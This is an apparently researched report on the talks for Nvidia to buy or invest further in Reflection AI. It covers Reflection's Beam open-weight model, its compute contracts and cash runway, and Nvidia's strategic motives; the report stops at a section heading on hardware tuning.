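# Nvidia's talks to buy Reflection AI or raise its $800 million stake

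## What was reported, and who the two companies are

Reflection AI is an American startup that develops open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run. Nvidia is the dominant maker of AI chips and a major investor in Reflection. On Saturday, October 10, 2026, the Financial Times (FT) reported that Nvidia was in talks to buy Reflection or add to its $800 million investment in the company. Neither company has announced a deal. Public information about the talks comes from unnamed people who spoke to the FT and one who spoke to Bloomberg, which published a narrower account.

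### The two companies

Nvidia sells the processors on which companies train and run AI models. In July 2026 its market value was around $5 trillion and its profit margin 75%, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026). Nvidia invests some of its money in companies that buy its chips, so trouble for either side becomes trouble for both. In January 2026 it put another $2 billion into CoreWeave, a cloud computing firm and key customer, which Bloomberg's *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion More in CoreWeave, Offers New Chip* (2026) describes as one of a run of "circular" financing deals. Bond investors worry about these deals. In July, when Nvidia was weighing a deal to back OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, the price of insuring Nvidia's bonds against default made its largest intraday jump since active trading in that insurance began the previous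 November.

Startups that train their own models are a large part of this spending. In *Why Nvidia Keeps Backing Would-Be Competitors to OpenAI*, Palazzolo describes new research labs that hope to outflank OpenAI and Anthropic, and names Nvidia as the investor driving most of them. Reflection is one of her examples.

Misha Laskin, now chief executive, and Ioannis Antonoglou founded Reflection in March 2024, according to Open Source For You's *Nvidia Backs Reflection AI With $800M In Pursuit Of Open-Weight AI*. Both had been researchers at Google DeepMind. The company first made an AI coding tool. Drew's *Nvidia Bet on Reflection for Open-Source AI*, citing a person familiar with the meeting, reports that one of the founders flew to California in August 2025 to meet Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who encouraged him to develop open models instead. Two months later Reflection raised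 $2 billion at a valuation of $8 billion, including $800 million from Nvidia. Open Source For You says Nvidia led the round. Palazzolo reports more precisely that Nvidia was by far the largest investor but avoided the title of lead. The other backers include the venture firms Sequoia Capital and Lightspeed Venture Partners and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. A buyer of the whole company would presumably have to satisfy them too.

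Reflection released its first open-weight model, Beam, on October 5, 2026, five days before the FT's report. By then it had signed two large contracts for compute, the chips and data center capacity needed to train and run models. Under a June agreement, it pays SpaceX $150 million a month from July 1, 2026 through 2029, after an initial ramp period, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). Forty-two months at that rate come to $6.3 billion. In July it signed a $1 billion deal with the cloud provider Nebius for Nvidia's newest chips, according to *Reflection signs a $1bn AI compute deal with Nebius* (Constantin, 2026). Together the contracts are worth up to $7.3 billion, more than three times what Reflection raised in October 2025. Commitments of that size give Reflection an obvious reason to talk to Nvidia, a rich investor that also makes the chips.

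It is unclear how much more Reflection has raised since then, or what its current price is. On March 25, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was in talks to raise $2.5 billion at a $25 billion valuation, according to Reuters' *Nvidia-backed Reflection AI eyes $25 billion valuation, WSJ reports* (Khanna, 2026). Laskin discussed the round on CNBC in April, but reports differ on what he said. According to *Nvidia reportedly in early talks to buy, acquihire or invest more* (Riley, 2026), he said the round had closed at a pre-money valuation of $25 billion. According to Reuters' *Nvidia in talks to invest further in Reflection AI or buy it* (2026), he said the company was still raising the money at that valuation. Open Source For You also describes the funding discussions as ongoing in mid-2026, which favors the Reuters version.

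A pre-money valuation is the price of a company before new investment is added. If the round closed at the size the Journal gave, Reflection's post-money valuation would be $27.5 billion. If it never closed, the last price investors are known to have paid is the $8 billion valuation of October 2025, and $25 billion is what Reflection was asking.

### Open weights, acqui-hires and merger review

A trained AI model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Most leading American developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model without asking. The developer may still keep the training data and training code private, so "open-weight" is more accurate than "open-source", the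 label much of the press uses for Reflection.

In an acqui-hire, a buyer hires a company's key staff and licenses its technology without buying the company. The company continues to exist, with its old shareholders and whatever business it can still run. Nvidia made such a deal with the chip startup Groq in December 2025.

Merger review is an antitrust authority's examination of whether a deal may substantially lessen competition. It can delay a large purchase for a long time and lead the authority to try to stop the deal. The FT reported that choosing an acqui-hire instead of a purchase might spare Nvidia a lengthy review. Summaries of the FT's report differ on how likely this is. Riley says the structure would "likely" avoid a long review, while Reuters says only that it would "potentially" do so.

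### What the FT and Bloomberg reported

Arash Massoudi, George Hammond, Michael Acton and George Steer of the FT wrote the original story. The fullest summary is by Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake*. People with direct knowledge of the matter told the FT that the talks were at an early stage and several deal structures were still under consideration. They said an agreement could come in the coming weeks, but the talks could also fail. The FT also reported that the Trump administration hopes Reflection will become a rival to cheap Chinese open models such as DeepSeek.

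The summaries agree on three forms that a deal could take:

- an acqui-hire;
- an agreement to supply Reflection with more chips;
- a larger equity stake for Nvidia.

The reports are less clear about an outright purchase. The FT opened by saying that Nvidia might buy Reflection, and Riley lists a full purchase as a separate option. But Constantin does not include one among the possible structures, and neither does *輝達據報磋商收購Reflection AI或增加投資*, a Chinese-language summary from the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報財經新聞). "Buy" in the headlines may partly refer to the acqui-hire, which would give Nvidia the people and the technology without the shares. The wording does not settle this, nor does it establish that a conventional takeover was ever the leading plan.

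Bloomberg's separate report relied on one person familiar with the matter. As Constantin relays it, that person said Nvidia was in talks to increase its investment in Reflection or offer it computing power, and that the talks were early and the two sides had not agreed on terms. The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, carried the Bloomberg story on October 12 under a headline about expanding the investment, with no mention of a purchase.

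Set side by side, the two reports overlap on about half of the claims.

| Claim | The FT's sources | Bloomberg's source |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and Reflection are in talks | Yes | Yes |
| The talks are at an early stage | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia may invest more | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia may supply chips or computing power | Yes | Yes |
| The two sides have agreed no terms | Implied: several structures still open | Yes |
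| Nvidia may buy Reflection | Yes | No |
| Nvidia may hire the staff and license the technology | Yes | No |
| An agreement could come within weeks | Yes | No |
| The talks could fall apart | Yes | No |

The claims with two sources describe a kind of deal Nvidia makes routinely. In March 2026, for example, it made a new investment in Thinking Machines Lab, former OpenAI executive Mira Murati's company, and agreed to supply it with at least a gigawatt of computing power, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia to Invest in Thinking Machines Lab and Supply AI Chips* (2026). Only an acquisition or acqui-hire would change who controls Reflection's staff and technology, and the FT alone has reported either possibility.

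The claims that only the FT reported may still be true. Bloomberg's source did not contradict them, and one person close to a negotiation may know only part of it. The FT also had more than one source and said they had direct knowledge. Even the claims in both reports may not have independent sources, since Bloomberg's source could also have spoken to the FT, and nobody outside the two newsrooms can check. The many articles that followed add no evidence because they repeat the same two reports. Constantin notes that her outlet, The Next Web, had not independently verified the FT's story.

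### How the companies responded

Reuters published two versions of its story. In the first, dated October 10, Reuters said it could not immediately verify the FT's report and that neither Nvidia nor Reflection had responded to requests for comment made outside business hours. In the later version, which the Bangladeshi site bdnews24 carried on October 11, Reflection had declined to comment and Nvidia still had not responded.

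Neither company has confirmed or denied the talks on the record. Companies commonly decline to comment on deal talks whether or not the talks are real, so Reflection's answer is little evidence either way.

### What has happened since

News searches on December 6, 2026, eight weeks after the FT's report, found no report of a signing, a denial, a collapse of the talks or a new funding round, though the searches were not exhaustive. The most recent item, *NVIDIA reportedly in talks for a bigger Reflection AI deal* (Mark, 2026), was posted on Investment Watch Blog on November 30. It summarizes the October reports and links to The Star's copy of Bloomberg's story, but contains no new information despite its later date.

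| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Reflection raises $2 billion at an $8 billion valuation, with $800 million from Nvidia |
| March 25, 2026 | The Wall Street Journal reports talks to raise $2.5 billion at $25 billion |
| April 2026 | Laskin gives CNBC a pre-money valuation of $25 billion; accounts differ on whether the round had closed |
| June 2026 | Reflection agrees to rent computing power from SpaceX through 2029 |
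| July 2026 | Reflection signs a $1 billion compute deal with Nebius |
| October 5, 2026 | Reflection releases Beam |
| October 10, 2026 | The FT reports the talks with Nvidia; Bloomberg reports separately on more investment or computing power |
| October 11, 2026 | Reuters' later version appears, in which Reflection declines to comment |
| November 30, 2026 | A blog post repeats the October reports |
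| December 6, 2026 | No public sign of a deal, a denial or a collapse |

Eight weeks have passed since the FT's report referred to the "coming weeks." That makes it only slightly less likely that an agreement was close, because the phrase set no deadline and the same sources warned that the talks could fail.

Nvidia's dealings with OpenAI show how long a deal can stay unsettled. In September 2025 the companies announced a signed letter of intent for an investment of up to $100 billion. The negotiations had broken down by the end of January 2026, after some people inside Nvidia expressed concerns, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Bloomberg's *Nvidia Halts Plan to Invest $100 Billion in OpenAI, WSJ Says* (2026). Six months later Nvidia was weighing a different deal with OpenAI. If an announced plan with a signed letter can collapse and return in another form, early talks with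 no agreed terms certainly can too, and the public might hear of it late or not at all.

The lack of news is stronger evidence against some outcomes than others. A signed purchase of Reflection for close to $25 billion would be very hard to keep quiet for long, because it would be roughly twice the size of Nvidia's $12.9 billion acquisition of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, which Nvidia confirmed in September. An acqui-hire would move well-known people to a new employer, and someone would probably notice. Nvidia could invest more money or supply more chips with less attention. Nvidia and Thinking Machines announced their agreement in a joint statement, but they had no evident need to do so, and they left out the terms. If Nvidia and Reflection have already signed something, it is most likely a modest investment or supply agreement.

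## What Reflection has to sell

Reflection has one finished model, about 230 employees, some early customers and two very large contracts for rented chips. The model has had most of the attention, but a buyer has the least reason to pay for it because Reflection gives it away.

### Beam

Reflection announced Beam on October 5, 2026, with early access for some users, and published the weights on October 16, six days after the FT reported the talks. Beam has 501 billion parameters, and Reflection built it for coding and agent work, in which a model carries out a long task by itself using tools such as a command line. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reports that Beam has the permissive Apache 2.0 license, so anyone, including Nvidia, can already use it commercially for free.

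Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that much of its network consists of subnetworks called experts. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a small component called a router selects only a few experts to process it. An ordinary neural network uses every parameter for every token. OpenAI's 2025 open-weight models are also mixture-of-experts models, Fortune (2025) reported.

For each token, Beam uses 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters, or 4.6%, so the computation per token is close to that of an ordinary model with 23 billion parameters. The hardware still has to hold all the experts in memory, because the router may select any of them. At two bytes per parameter, Beam takes up about a terabyte. Reflection also offers compressed versions, which store each parameter in fewer bits and lose some quality.

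The design is standard among large open models. The table compares Beam with two American models and three older Chinese ones. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Singh, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the American models, and the Chinese models' sizes come from Huxiu's *Reflection AI发布开放权重模型Beam，主攻编程与推理任务* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active |
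|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | Reflection (US) | 501 billion | 23 billion | 4.6% |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta (US) | 816 billion | 42 billion | 5.1% |
| Trinity Large | Arcee (US) | 400 billion | 13 billion | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek (China) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot (China) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | Zhipu (China) | 355 billion | 32 billion | 9.0% |

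Reflection trained Beam from scratch, and its founders say they did not use distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). Pretraining, the first stage, used 23.8 trillion tokens, compared with 14.8 trillion for DeepSeek-V3. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six operations per active parameter per token, which for Beam is 6 × 23 billion × 23.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The estimate for DeepSeek-V3 is about the same, because it had more active parameters but less data. DeepSeek published that model in December 2024, so pretraining on this scale was not new.

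### The reinforcement learning run

Reflection bases its claim to stand out on the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the attempts that succeed. The company says its run was one of the largest by any open-weight developer. According to Marshall, it used 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for four weeks and produced more than 100 million attempts. That is about 7 million chip-hours, or roughly four minutes of chip time per attempt. The practice tasks ran on ordinary processors rented from Google and Amazon, and Reflection used 883,006 virtual processors in 23 clusters at the peak.

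Reflection also penalized Beam for using unnecessary tokens. Ioannis Antonoglou, the co-founder and chief technology officer, told Marshall that if a team applies such a penalty naively, the model "will just learn to not solve the task." Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model gains 1 point for solving a task and loses 0.01 points for every thousand tokens, so a full attempt of 30,000 tokens loses 0.3 points. If the model solves a hard problem 20% of the time, trying earns 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 points on average, while giving up at once earns about zero, so training will push the model toward giving up. If its success rate were 60%, trying would earn 0.3 points on average and training would favor it.

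Antonoglou's answer was a very large amount of reinforcement learning, which he said teaches a model both to solve the task and to be brief. He also said the shorter answers did not make Beam less capable. That is a strong claim from an interested party, and testing it would require comparing Beam with a version trained without the penalty.

A training run of this size needs reliable engineering as well as chips. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* that Reflection wrote its own software to catch mismatches between the parts of its training system. Another program detects some data errors and restarts the run from an earlier point. Reflection claims almost no downtime over two months of training. A buyer would not get this engineering experience by downloading the weights, but could hire people from elsewhere who have it.

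Riley reports that Beam was trained on the GB300 systems Reflection rents from SpaceX. The two months of training cost at most about $300 million in rent, assuming they used everything Reflection was paying SpaceX for. That figure excludes salaries, failed experiments and the processors from Google and Amazon. It is a little over 1% of the $25 billion valuation Reflection sought in the spring, before it had released any model of this kind, so most of that price must be for what the company might do next.

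### How Beam compares

Beam is a competitive open model, but not the best. In Reflection's own published results, as reported by Huxiu, Beam is level with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on coding and agent tasks, close to Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, and behind Moonshot's Kimi K3 in overall ability. Neither Beam nor Meta's Muse Spark Open matches the top Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a common test of command-line tasks, according to the companies' own scores.

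Meta released Muse Spark Open one day before Beam's weights came out. Lambert (2026), who writes about open models, calls it the strongest American open model "by quite some margin" in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*. He places it near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which implies that Beam trails all four. He still considers Beam relevant. By his count, more than 20 Chinese open models would be better than the best Western one if Beam and Muse Spark Open didn't exist.

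Independent scores for Beam are harder to find. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, introduced a new version of its Intelligence Index on October 27. The index combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The announcement gives no score for Beam, but it does set a ceiling:

| Model | Weights available on October 27 | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | No, closed model | 58 |
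| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | Not yet | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | No, closed model | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Yes | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | Yes | 32 |
| Beam (Reflection) | Yes | 32 or lower, if tested |

The last row is an inference from the firm's statement that DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models lead among those with released weights. Beam's weights had been out for 11 days by then. The same reasoning applies to FrontierCode 2.0, a test in which a model changes real software and passes only if a maintainer would accept the change. The best open model scored 28% and the best closed one 46%. Coding is Beam's main purpose, so a score above 28% would have been newsworthy.

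Reflection pitches Beam as costing less per finished task. It says Beam needs between a quarter and a third as many tokens as GLM-5.3 for reasoning problems of similar difficulty. If that holds, a company selling access to Beam could charge three times GLM-5.3's price per token without raising the customer's bill, because customers pay for the number of tokens used. Beam would also have to solve the problems about as often, or the tokens used in repeated attempts would cancel out the saving.

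Some outside evidence supports this. On October 5 Artificial Analysis posted that early indicators suggested Beam would be among the most token-efficient open models for its level of intelligence, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Reflection's Beam model draws an independent token-efficiency verdict* (2026). Reflection had given the firm access before releasing the weights. Antonoglou cited the post when he told Marshall that Beam compares favorably with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but the post does not mention DeepSeek. Reflection's chart of Beam's scores against its token use also leaves out DeepSeek, an awkward omission because DeepSeek is the Chinese developer best known for efficiency.

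Reflection had not yet set a price when the weights came out, so nobody could check the cost claim in dollars. Four providers already listed Meta's model at $1.25 per million tokens read and $4.25 per million written.

### The team, its products and its revenue

The company had about 230 employees in July 2026, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. Its founders come from reinforcement learning. Antonoglou worked on AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that learned the board game Go partly by playing against itself and beat the world's best players. Huxiu describes both founders as core members of the AlphaGo team. The description fits Antonoglou better than his co-founder, Misha Laskin, who joined DeepMind years after AlphaGo's famous matches.

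Reflection's website presents large-scale reinforcement learning as the way to the next advance in AI, and the founders' background, the company's strategy and Beam's training all focus on it. This makes the team unusually coherent, but it also means that much of the company's value depends on one idea, which larger laboratories are pursuing too, and on a few people who could leave.

Reflection has a short track record. Its first product was Asimov, an agent that answered engineers' questions about their company's software. Asimov drew on a team's code and Slack messages, using many small agents to find material for one larger model to reason about, according to a profile of the company on YesPress. FutureSearch notes that Asimov ran on other companies' models, so it is evidence that Reflection could build a product, but only Beam is evidence that it could train a leading model. Reflection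 first aimed to release its flagship model in early 2026 and missed that target by more than half a year. The release still came earlier than at least one close observer expected, since FutureSearch's median forecast in August was January 25, 2027.

Reflection plans to sell to organizations that want to control their own AI and cannot or will not use a Chinese model. It intends to charge large companies and governments for hosted models and for installing models on their own machines, including those cut off from the internet. To protect that business, it planned from the start to keep its datasets and full training pipeline private, according to Particle.news' *Nvidia Leads $2 Billion Round for Reflection AI*.

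Reflection has since given away more than the weights. Its October release included code for adapting Beam to particular uses, tools for checking how an adaptation changes its abilities and safeguards, and a small companion model that speeds Beam up by drafting text for it to check. All of this makes Beam easier to adopt, but it also makes it easier for another company to sell the same services. Baseten, which runs models for other businesses, is already a partner and sets its own price for Beam.

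Searches in early December 2026 found no revenue figure for Reflection. Its hosted version of Beam was free during a public test when the weights came out. The company has deals with several US government agencies, according to *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026), and it takes part in a Department of Energy research program. It is unclear how much any of these pay. Demand may be higher than the test scores suggest, since Lambert finds that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese models of similar size and performance.

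Reflection's largest project outside the United States is a planned 250-megawatt data center in South Korea with Shinsegae, a retail group. Huxiu reports that the US commerce secretary attended in support of the agreement, which shows that Reflection can get political backing for selling American models abroad. The project's commercial value is much less certain. A data center of that size, filled with current chips, would plausibly cost more than Reflection has ever raised, and it is not clear who would pay for it. Until that is known, a buyer could reasonably treat the project as an opportunity but pay little for it.

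### The compute contracts

Reflection's agreement with SpaceX covers GB300 chips and other hardware at Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis. Payments of $150 million a month would total $6.3 billion over the full term, but either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice after the first three months, Axios reports.

If the three months began with the first full payment on July 1, Reflection could first give notice around October 1. If it did, it would pay for about six months including the 90-day notice period, or $900 million. From then on, it is committed to paying for only the next 90 days, or about $450 million. Reflection gained the right to leave within days of Beam's announcement and the FT's report on the talks. The timing may be a coincidence, but Reflection was free to reconsider its largest cost just as it was discussing new sources of compute with Nvidia.

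SpaceX has the same right. Anthropic and Google also rent Elon Musk's computing capacity, and SpaceX could give Reflection's share to a customer that pays more. Anyone who bought Reflection for its access to chips would be assured of about three months of supply from Colossus 2, but not of the remaining three years.

The smaller Nebius contract also runs through 2029, according to Constantin, and Nebius has confirmed it. Its $1 billion comes to about $24 million a month if spread evenly from mid-July 2026. It is unclear whether Reflection can end this contract early, so it is safer to assume that it owes the full amount.

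### How long the money lasts

Reflection had raised $2.13 billion through October 2025, according to YesPress. If it also raised the full $2.5 billion it was seeking in spring 2026, its total funding is $4.63 billion.

Whether it did is still unclear, because Riley and Reuters give conflicting accounts of Laskin's CNBC interview. In early October Huxiu put the total raised at more than $4 billion, which would mean at least $1.9 billion of new money, but Huxiu may have just added the reported round to the earlier ones. Riley and Reuters could both be partly right, because startups often close a round in stages, taking money from the first investors while they look for more.

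The contracts also make it likely that Reflection received at least part of its 2026 round. When it signed them, it could expect to pay a minimum of about $900 million to SpaceX and, unless it could get out of that contract, $1 billion to Nebius. Together that is nearly all of the $2.13 billion, some of which it must already have spent, so signing without new money would have been reckless.

The table shows both cases, assuming that on July 1, 2026, Reflection still had all the money it had ever raised, and that it keeps both contracts to the end, pays for nothing else and earns nothing. The monthly cost is $174 million.

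| | 2026 round closed in full | 2026 round never closed |
|---|---|---|
| Total raised | $4.63 billion | $2.13 billion |
| Compute contracts through 2029 | $7.3 billion | $7.3 billion |
| Shortfall | $2.67 billion | $5.17 billion |
| Compute the money would cover | 27 months | 12 months |
| Money runs out | September 2028 | July 2027 |

Without revenue or new investment, the real dates would be earlier. Reflection had already been paying staff and renting chips for two years before July 2026. At an assumed $500,000 per person, its 230 employees cost $115 million a year, compared with about $2.1 billion for compute. Further chip contracts would matter much more than salaries, and Reflection will need more chips if it wants to catch up with the leading Chinese models.

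Revenue would push the dates back. To cover the smaller shortfall, Reflection would need revenue, after other costs, to average about $64 million a month from July 2026 through the end of 2029. That is a lot for a company whose main product was free in October, but it is not an absurd target for one selling to governments and large companies, if the sales come soon.

So Reflection probably needs much more money, or cheaper compute, within about two years if it keeps its present plans. That doesn't mean the company is in trouble now or has to sell itself. It could raise another round, as AI startups routinely do long before their cash runs out, or give SpaceX notice and train on fewer chips. Training on fewer chips would save the most money, but it would also weaken the case for paying $25 billion for a company whose method depends on very large training runs.

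How pressing the need is depends on Reflection's bank balance, monthly spending and signed sales, none of which is public. Nvidia may know more, since large investors often receive regular financial reports from the companies they back. If so, it can judge better than any rival bidder how long Reflection can wait.

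## Why Nvidia might want to own an open-weight model developer

Neither company has explained the talks, so Nvidia's reasons for wanting Reflection can only be inferred. Nvidia has spent years and billions of dollars on open models, and its executives have often said why. Their statements and the company's deals suggest five possible motives: selling more chips, depending less on a few large customers, tuning models to Nvidia hardware, gaining researchers, and offering an American alternative to Chinese models. Only some of these would require Nvidia to own a developer.

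Much of the evidence comes from Jensen Huang, who has since resigned as chief executive and left the board. Nvidia announced his departure on November 12, 2026, a month after the FT's report. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, is interim chief executive while the board looks for a successor. Huang's remarks are therefore good evidence of why Nvidia entered the talks, but weaker evidence of whether it still wants a deal.

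### Nvidia's own models

Nvidia has published open-weight models under the name Nemotron since 2023. The Nemotron 3 models have about 30 billion, 100 billion and 500 billion parameters, according to AI Productivity's *Nvidia Commits $26 Billion in Cloud Compute to Build Open-Weight AI Models*. The largest is about the size of Beam. Nvidia also gives away more than Reflection does. Lambert notes in Interconnects' *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens* that Nvidia releases its training code and all the data it legally can.

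Nvidia vice president Bryan Catanzaro told Interconnects in February 2026 that more than 500 people work on Nemotron. He said the program is meant to teach Nvidia how to design better computing systems and to support companies that build on open models. According to *英伟达：开源 AI 正掀起一场软件界的工业革命* (杨, 2026), Kari Briski, another vice president, said in December that Nvidia treats open models like CUDA-X, its collection of software libraries for its chips. Nvidia has long used software to make its chips more useful, and on this view free models serve the same purpose.

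The usual figure for Nvidia's spending on open models is $26 billion, but sources disagree about what it covers. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* reports that Nvidia disclosed a plan to spend that sum over five years in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and that executives confirmed the plan to Wired. AI Productivity, a minor site, says the $26 billion in the same filing is what Nvidia has committed to pay cloud companies through fiscal 2031, for its research and for DGX Cloud, the computing service it rents to others. If that is right, the filing shows a large computing budget, and only the executives' statements to Wired link the whole sum to open models.

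In March 2026 Nvidia launched the Nemotron Coalition, a group of AI companies that agreed to help develop a shared open model. Reflection was one of the eight initial members, along with Mistral AI, Thinking Machines Lab, Perplexity, Cursor, LangChain, Black Forest Labs and Sarvam. Nvidia and Mistral were to build the first base model, the foundation for Nemotron 4, and the other members would contribute data, tests and expertise to the model's later training.

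The press release is vague about Reflection's part. It mentions Reflection's work on "dependable open systems" and quotes Laskin on keeping AI from being controlled by a few companies, but it specifies no payments, staff or deadlines. Membership shows that the two companies were already working together seven months before the talks became public, but not that Nvidia had any claim on Reflection's technology.

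### Nvidia's investments in young labs

Nvidia's $800 million investment in Reflection was one of several. Palazzolo of The Information writes that Nvidia told Poolside, another AI startup, that it would invest up to $1 billion in a $2 billion round. Nvidia was also in talks to invest in Humans&, a lab founded by a former researcher at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

These sums are small by Nvidia's standards. Kress told investors in August 2026 that the company had put nearly $50 billion into AI labs, which she called "a small fraction" of its expected free cash flow, according to *Nvidia’s $13 billion Hugging Face bet reveals Jensen Huang’s vision* (Estrada, 2026). Reflection's $800 million is less than 2% of that $50 billion. Nvidia has invested in several labs, but by far its largest investment is in OpenAI, a closed-model company that already buys its chips in bulk. AI Productivity puts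 that investment at $30 billion, which is probably most of the total.

### The agreement to buy Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs the main website where developers share open models. On September 3, 2026, Nvidia announced an agreement to buy it for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion of that goes to Hugging Face's shareholders, and up to $1 billion is an equity pool to retain employees who join Nvidia, PYMNTS reports, citing Reuters. Nvidia said in an SEC filing that it expects the deal to close in the first half of 2027, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B*. Regulators still have to clear the deal.

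Huang promised in Nvidia's announcement that "NVIDIA compute will not be required to build on or deploy through Hugging Face." He also said the site would continue to support other companies' chips and models from every developer. Nvidia could keep its promise not to require its hardware and still make its own products easier to use.

Eric Hartford, who publishes open models on Hugging Face, describes the company's Transformers software library as the gatekeeper for model releases. In *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji* (Forlini, 2026), he says Nvidia's ownership will give the library's maintainers a reason to favor Nvidia even if nobody plans it. Hugging Face had worried about its independence before. According to an FT report that Forlini cites, it refused $500 million from Nvidia in 2025, at a valuation of $7 billion, because the investment would have made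 Nvidia its largest minority shareholder.

Nvidia is buying Hugging Face for about 86 times its annual revenue of roughly $150 million, so sales can't be the main reason. That makes it more plausible that Nvidia would pay a high price for Reflection, which has published no revenue figure. But Hugging Face has 18 million users and no close equivalent, while Reflection is one of several American companies that publish large models.

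Hugging Face also gives Nvidia something different from what it would get with Reflection. The table compares them with Nemotron.

| | Hosting platform | In-house models | Independent developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's example | Hugging Face, purchase pending | Nemotron | Reflection, in talks |
| What Nvidia would control | Where developers find models, and data on what they download | What to train, when, and for which chips | The same, plus an outside team with its own customers and name |
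| What could go wrong | Developers stop trusting the site and leave | The models fall behind | Key staff leave, or customers wanted an independent supplier |
| Likely conflict with Nvidia's customers | Nvidia could favor its own chips and models | Nvidia gives away what they sell | Nvidia would also compete for their contracts |

If both deals went through, Nvidia would own Hugging Face and two of the model families on it, and would supply the chips that run most of the models there. Hugging Face already offers some of what makes Reflection appealing, because Nvidia can see how many people download Beam without owning it.

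### Selling more chips

When Nvidia released Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a small free model, in August 2026, Huang argued that free AI means more demand for chips, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Unveils New Open-Source AI Model* (2026). Models and chips are what economists call complements, products that people use together, like printers and ink. If one becomes cheaper, people buy more of the other, so Nvidia has a reason to make models cheap.

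The argument depends on total AI use going up. In a hypothetical example, a company pays a closed lab $100 for a job, and the lab spends $40 of that on computing. If the company switches to a free model and does the same job with $40 of computing, it saves $60, but Nvidia sells no more chips. Nvidia gains if the company spends some of its savings on more AI, or if the closed lab was using another firm's chips. Nvidia could also lose sales, since the lab might have spent part of the other $60 on Nvidia chips to train its next model.

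Use of open models might well grow. Nvidia wants companies to adapt them to their own work, and Briski gave the example of CodeRabbit, which fine-tuned a Nemotron model for $100. At that price many companies could try it. Lambert is more cautious, arguing in *Open-source AI without Jensen* (2026) that chips are so scarce that companies running open models have little need to undercut each other, which keeps the models far from a cheap commodity. Lambert's best guess in August was that open models would end up with many specialized uses, such as agents that handle repetitive tasks on a company's private data, while closed labs kept the most valuable work.

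If Nvidia bought Reflection for $25 billion, the valuation Reflection sought in the spring, it would have to sell roughly $33 billion more in chips to earn the money back at its 75% profit margin. Spread over five years, that is $6.7 billion a year, or about 3% of the $215.9 billion in revenue that AI Productivity gives for Nvidia's last fiscal year. This is a plausible target for a company growing as fast as Nvidia, although the rough calculation ignores taxes, interest and Reflection's running costs.

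But the weakest part of this motive is the assumption that owning Reflection would add sales. Reflection already gives away Beam, which already runs on Nvidia chips. Ownership would add sales only if Reflection would otherwise run short of money, stop publishing its weights or move to another company's hardware. Nvidia could guard against all three more cheaply with an investment or a supply agreement.

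### Depending less on a few customers

Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager at Argent Capital Management, estimates in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* that about 70% of Nvidia's revenue comes from seven companies: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI. Several of them are designing their own chips. Ellerbroek thinks Nvidia is responding by trying to increase competition among model developers and cloud companies, so that their prices fall and more of the profit goes to chipmakers.

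The number is one investor's estimate, but others see the same motive. Palazzolo attributes Nvidia's investments in young labs to Huang's wish for a broader customer base. Lambert argues that Nvidia still has this financial interest now that Huang has left.

If Ellerbroek's share held for last fiscal year's revenue, the seven spent about $151 billion and everyone else about $65 billion. To cut the seven's share to 60% by broadening its customer base, without selling the seven less, Nvidia would need another $36 billion a year from everyone else. That is an increase of more than half, and more than any single startup could supply.

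Reflection's own use of compute barely reduces Nvidia's dependence on the seven, because its largest compute contract is with SpaceX, which is one of them and buys the chips from Nvidia. Many companies that use Beam will also rent from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which may offer their own chips as a cheaper option. Reflection would reduce Nvidia's dependence only through customers that buy their own machines or rent from smaller clouds such as Nebius.

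Some of Reflection's intended customers fit that description, because it wants to install models on the machines of governments and large companies. Nvidia is after the same buyers. At its Washington conference in early December, it urged companies to run models locally, with the slogan "own your own intelligence" (Martindale, 2026, *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super*). This is the best commercial fit between the two companies, though Nvidia could still get the same benefit through a partnership.

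### Tuning models to Nvidia hardware

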